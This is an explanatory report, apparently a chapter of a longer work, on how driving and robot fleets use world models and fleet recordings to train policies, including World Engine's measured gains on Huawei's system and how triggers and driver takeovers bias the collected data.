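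Waymo (2026) also introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light). The company built it by further training Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, for driving. The model is meant to simulate situations the fleet has never observed, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Its knowledge of these situations comes from the general video used to train Genie 3, and Waymo has no recordings to check it against. An engineer can see whether the elephant looks right, but not whether it would react to a braking car as a real one would.

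Tesla has documented only some of what it has announced. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, presented the company's system at a computer-vision workshop in Honolulu, in a talk listed as *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). Longport describes Tesla's "World Simulator" as a neural network, trained on fleet data, that generates continuous driving scenes from several cameras. Longport lists its uses as closed-loop evaluation, the re-creation of dangerous situations and extreme tests. In an earnings call excerpt posted in the forum thread *AI driver learns in simulated environments*, Tesla's management claims that the simulator allows "a very powerful reinforcement learning loop".

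According to these statements, fleet data train the world model and the policy trains in it. The statements include no retraining schedule and no comparison with and without the simulator, and they don't show which released version, if any, learned from driving generated by the world model.

At 500 years of driving a day, Tesla's fleet would cover as much driving as comma.ai's whole training set in about 14 minutes, but what Tesla learns depends on which data it keeps.

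### Toolmakers and tests on public data

Some companies train policies in a world model without showing that they retrain it on data from their fleets. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fine-tuning a driving policy by reinforcement learning inside a world model. The training and test scenes came from NavSim, a public benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show that Xiaomi's own cars supply retraining data. The policy was also evaluated in simulation, so the results can't rule out that it exploits errors in the world model.

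NVIDIA mainly supplies tools to other developers. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a policy drives in scenes that a generative model produces in real time, and the stated purpose is safe evaluation. *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* offers tools for training in such a closed loop. *Into the Omniverse* describes software that changes the weather, lighting and terrain of existing scenes, along with 40,000 generated clips for developers.

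| Operator | Do fleet data retrain the world model? | Does the policy train in it? | How often | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma.ai | Yes | Yes, by imitation | Several versions in 2025 and early 2026 | Company's release notes and usage data |
| Waymo | Not spelled out for the simulator | Yes, by reinforcement learning | Not stated | Company's own account |
| Tesla | Company says so | Company says so | Not stated | Talks and an earnings call |
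| Xiaomi | Not shown | Yes, by reinforcement learning | One experiment | Simulation on public data |
| NVIDIA | Depends on the customer | Tools allow it | Depends on the customer | Company's own account |

### Measured gains on a production system

*World Engine* (2026) provides the most direct measurements of what fleet recordings can add. Its developers tested the method first on nuPlan, a public collection of driving logs, and then on Huawei's driver-assistance system, which runs on over a million vehicles. The method finds failures in the logs and multiplies them:

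1. A policy learns to imitate the recorded driving.
2. The policy plans a path through every logged scene, and a simple simulator checks the path against the recorded traffic. A collision or a departure from the road marks the scene as a failure.
3. The software rebuilds each failed scene in three dimensions, so that it can render the view from a car that takes a different path.
4. A learned traffic model generates many variations, such as a neighbouring car that cuts in harder.
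5. The policy trains on these variations by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from its earlier behaviour and with ordinary driving mixed in.

The second step is like a silent test run in the data centre. In the table, the success rate is the percentage of rare, dangerous nuPlan scenes that the policy completed. Progress measures how far the policy got, and the overall score combines safety with driving quality.

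| Extra training after imitation | Success rate | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Logs of common scenes | 69.6 | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Logs of rare scenes | 73.4 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Fixed synthetic versions of rare scenes | 87.2 | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Driving in rebuilt rare scenes | 78.0 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| The same, with learned traffic | 88.9 | 47.7 | 70.1 |

More training on common logs did not improve the overall score in dangerous scenes, and even rare logs helped little until the policy could act in them and observe the consequences. The full method cut failures from 26% to 11% and beat a policy trained by imitation on more than twice as much data. Extrapolating beyond the range they measured, the developers estimate that imitation alone would need about ten times as much data to match it.

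The production test applied the same method to a base model trained on over 80,000 hours of recordings from more than 100 cities. In Huawei's test simulator, collisions fell by 45.5% in rare cut-ins, 24.1% at intersections and 13.2% with moving objects in ordinary scenes. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of collisions as well as the percentages. A fall from 220 collisions to 120 would be much stronger evidence than a fall from 22 to 12, though both round to 45.5%.

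The road test was too short to add much evidence. Over about 200 km in Shanghai, the improved policy needed no interventions and the base policy needed one. If both policies averaged one intervention per 200 km, each would have a 37% chance of completing the test without one.

The developers completed only one round. When they tried more on the nuPlan policy, which has 58.3 million parameters, further rounds tended to destabilise it. They suspect that a network this small can't learn new corrections without disturbing old ones, and leave open whether larger models would have the same problem. The strongest measurements from fleet data therefore cover a single pass through the loop, and the nuPlan experiment is the only reported attempt to repeat it.

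### Clips per million miles

A trigger's yield depends on a few rates, which companies rarely publish, so the figures below are illustrative assumptions. The event is another car cutting in so closely that it forces hard braking, and the fleet is made up of privately owned cars whose drivers supervise the driving system.

| Stage | Assumed rate | Left per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Close cut-ins on the road | One per 50,000 miles | 20 |
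| The trigger fires | 60% | 12 |
| The clip reaches the company | 80% | 9.6 |
| The clip survives filtering and labelling | 90% | 8.6 |
| The driver did not take over | 10% | 0.9 |

With a million cars that each drive 30 miles a day on the system, the company collects about 260 usable clips a day and needs 39 days to reach 10,000. At the same rate per mile, a driverless fleet that covers four million miles a week collects about 35 clips a week and would need more than five years. All 35 of those clips show what the policy did, compared with only about 180 of the larger fleet's 1,800 weekly clips. The driverless fleet therefore collects ten times as many clips of the policy's behavior per mile.

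The trigger also fires on harmless moments. If it does so 120 times per million miles, only 9% of the uploaded clips contain a real cut-in. An automatic labeller that keeps 90% of the real cut-ins and 5% of the other clips raises that share to 64%, so about a third of the clips labelled as cut-ins in the training data would be mislabelled.

The eight cut-ins per million miles that the trigger misses are the hardest to learn about. The company could upload a random 0.1% of all driving as a check, but that sample would contain only one missed cut-in for every 125 million miles the fleet drives. The company can therefore operate the fleet for a long time without noticing what its triggers miss.

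Yield also falls as the policy improves, as with the tray-carrying robot's slips. A car that handles cut-ins smoothly brakes less sharply, and its driver takes over less often, so triggers that depend on hard braking or takeovers fire less. *World Engine* reports a similar effect with the stronger production model, which failed in a substantially smaller share of logged scenes. A company can compensate with a larger fleet, or by keeping all its old clips and testing each new policy against them.

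### How triggers distort frequencies

A trigger that fires on an event also changes how common the event looks. Suppose that cars in the next lane drift towards the line 10,000 times and cut in 500 of those times. A trigger for cut-ins catches 60% of them, producing 300 clips, and also fires on 1% of the 9,500 harmless drifts, producing 95 more. In the uploaded data, a drifting car cuts in 76% of the time, compared with 5% on the road.

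A world model trained only on these clips will generate traffic that is far too aggressive. A policy trained in it may brake whenever a nearby vehicle drifts slightly, which annoys passengers and risks rear-end collisions. The policy will also encounter few situations that show the braking was unnecessary.

Weighting each clip by one over its chance of upload corrects the distortion. The 300 cut-ins then count as 500 and the 95 harmless drifts as 9,500, which restores the cut-ins' 5% share. This works only if the company knows those chances, and no reweighting can account for moments that never trip a trigger. Bulk uploads like comma.ai's avoid much of the distortion but require storing a great deal of uneventful driving. *World Engine* also limits the effect of the distortion by mixing ordinary logs with its rebuilt failures in training.

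### What a takeover hides

When a driver takes over, the recording shows what happened after the driver acted, but not what the policy would have done next, which would have been the most useful outcome for training the world model. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 situations that look alike to the cameras, and the car would hit something in 300 of them if nobody intervened. Drivers notice cues that the cameras miss, such as a pedestrian's glance, so they take over in 90% of those 300 situations and 40% of the other 700. That makes 550 takeovers and leaves 450 situations, 30 of which end in collisions.

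| How the company treats takeovers | Estimated collision rate |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 6.7% (30 of 450) |
| Counts every one as safe | 3% (30 of 1,000) |
| Counts every one as a collision | 58% (580 of 1,000) |
| Truth | 30% (300 of 1,000) |

From the recordings alone, the true rate could be anywhere between 3% and 58%. If drivers reacted only to what the cameras also recorded, excluding takeovers would leave less data on dangerous situations but would not bias the estimate.

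Takeovers also interrupt the loop's usual correction of optimistic errors. A policy trained on the 6.7% estimate keeps driving into the dangerous situation, the driver takes over, and the new clip again contains no collision. The company can infer from a high takeover rate that something is wrong, but not how often the car would have crashed or which manoeuvre would have avoided a crash.

Waymo argues in its 2026 post that only full autonomy reveals situations that humans or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". The company has a commercial interest in this argument, since some competitors rely on supervised driving, but the reasoning holds. Even driverless cars leave gaps in the data, though. Waymo's cars have a separate safety layer that blocks risky plans, so they never record the results of those plans.

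Other road users also hide the consequences of a policy's mistakes by reacting to them. The only intervention in *World Engine*'s road test came when the base policy failed to react to a merging car and tried to accelerate, and the other driver abandoned the lane change to avoid a crash. With a less alert driver, the same mistake would have caused a collision.

A company can try to simulate the missing part by starting an imagined rollout at the moment of the takeover. Waymo's world model can replay a past drive with different actions, for example to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. But the simulator has to predict the kind of event that the recordings leave out. *World Engine*'s rebuilt scenes show visual faults when the car strays far from its recorded path, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* makes the same criticism of reconstruction in general. Generative models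 produce convincing images for longer, but the images may not follow the actions, as in the robot experiments.

The other option is to obtain dangerous transitions elsewhere. Collecting a wide range of hazardous driving on real roads is infeasible, so *ReSim* (2025) combines safe human driving with dangerous manoeuvres from a simulator. Without the dangerous examples, a world model tends to predict that every manoeuvre ends safely. The VLAW world model had the same problem with robot arms when it was trained only on expert trials. Closed courses, which Waymo also uses, can supply real outcomes for a limited set of staged events.

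### Robots that can fail safely

Fleets of robot arms and humanoids can use the same steps, and some developers plan to share tools between vehicles and robots. Longport reports that Tesla intends to use its simulator for robotics as well as driving. *World Engine* proposes applying its method to manipulation and legged robots but does not test it on them.

Robots in a warehouse or laundry have an advantage over cars because many of their failures do little damage. If 100 arms each folded 30 towels an hour for eight hours and succeeded 90% of the time, they would record 2,400 complete failures a day, compared with 500 real trials, successful or not, in the whole VLAW experiment. However, thousands of those failures might involve the same few towels and tables.

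The takeover problem also arises if remote operators step in whenever a robot struggles. Dropping a towel is harmless, so the company could have operators let a random 5% of struggling attempts run to the end. Those recordings would show how often the policy recovers without help, and because the attempts are chosen at random, the estimate would not depend on the operators' judgement.
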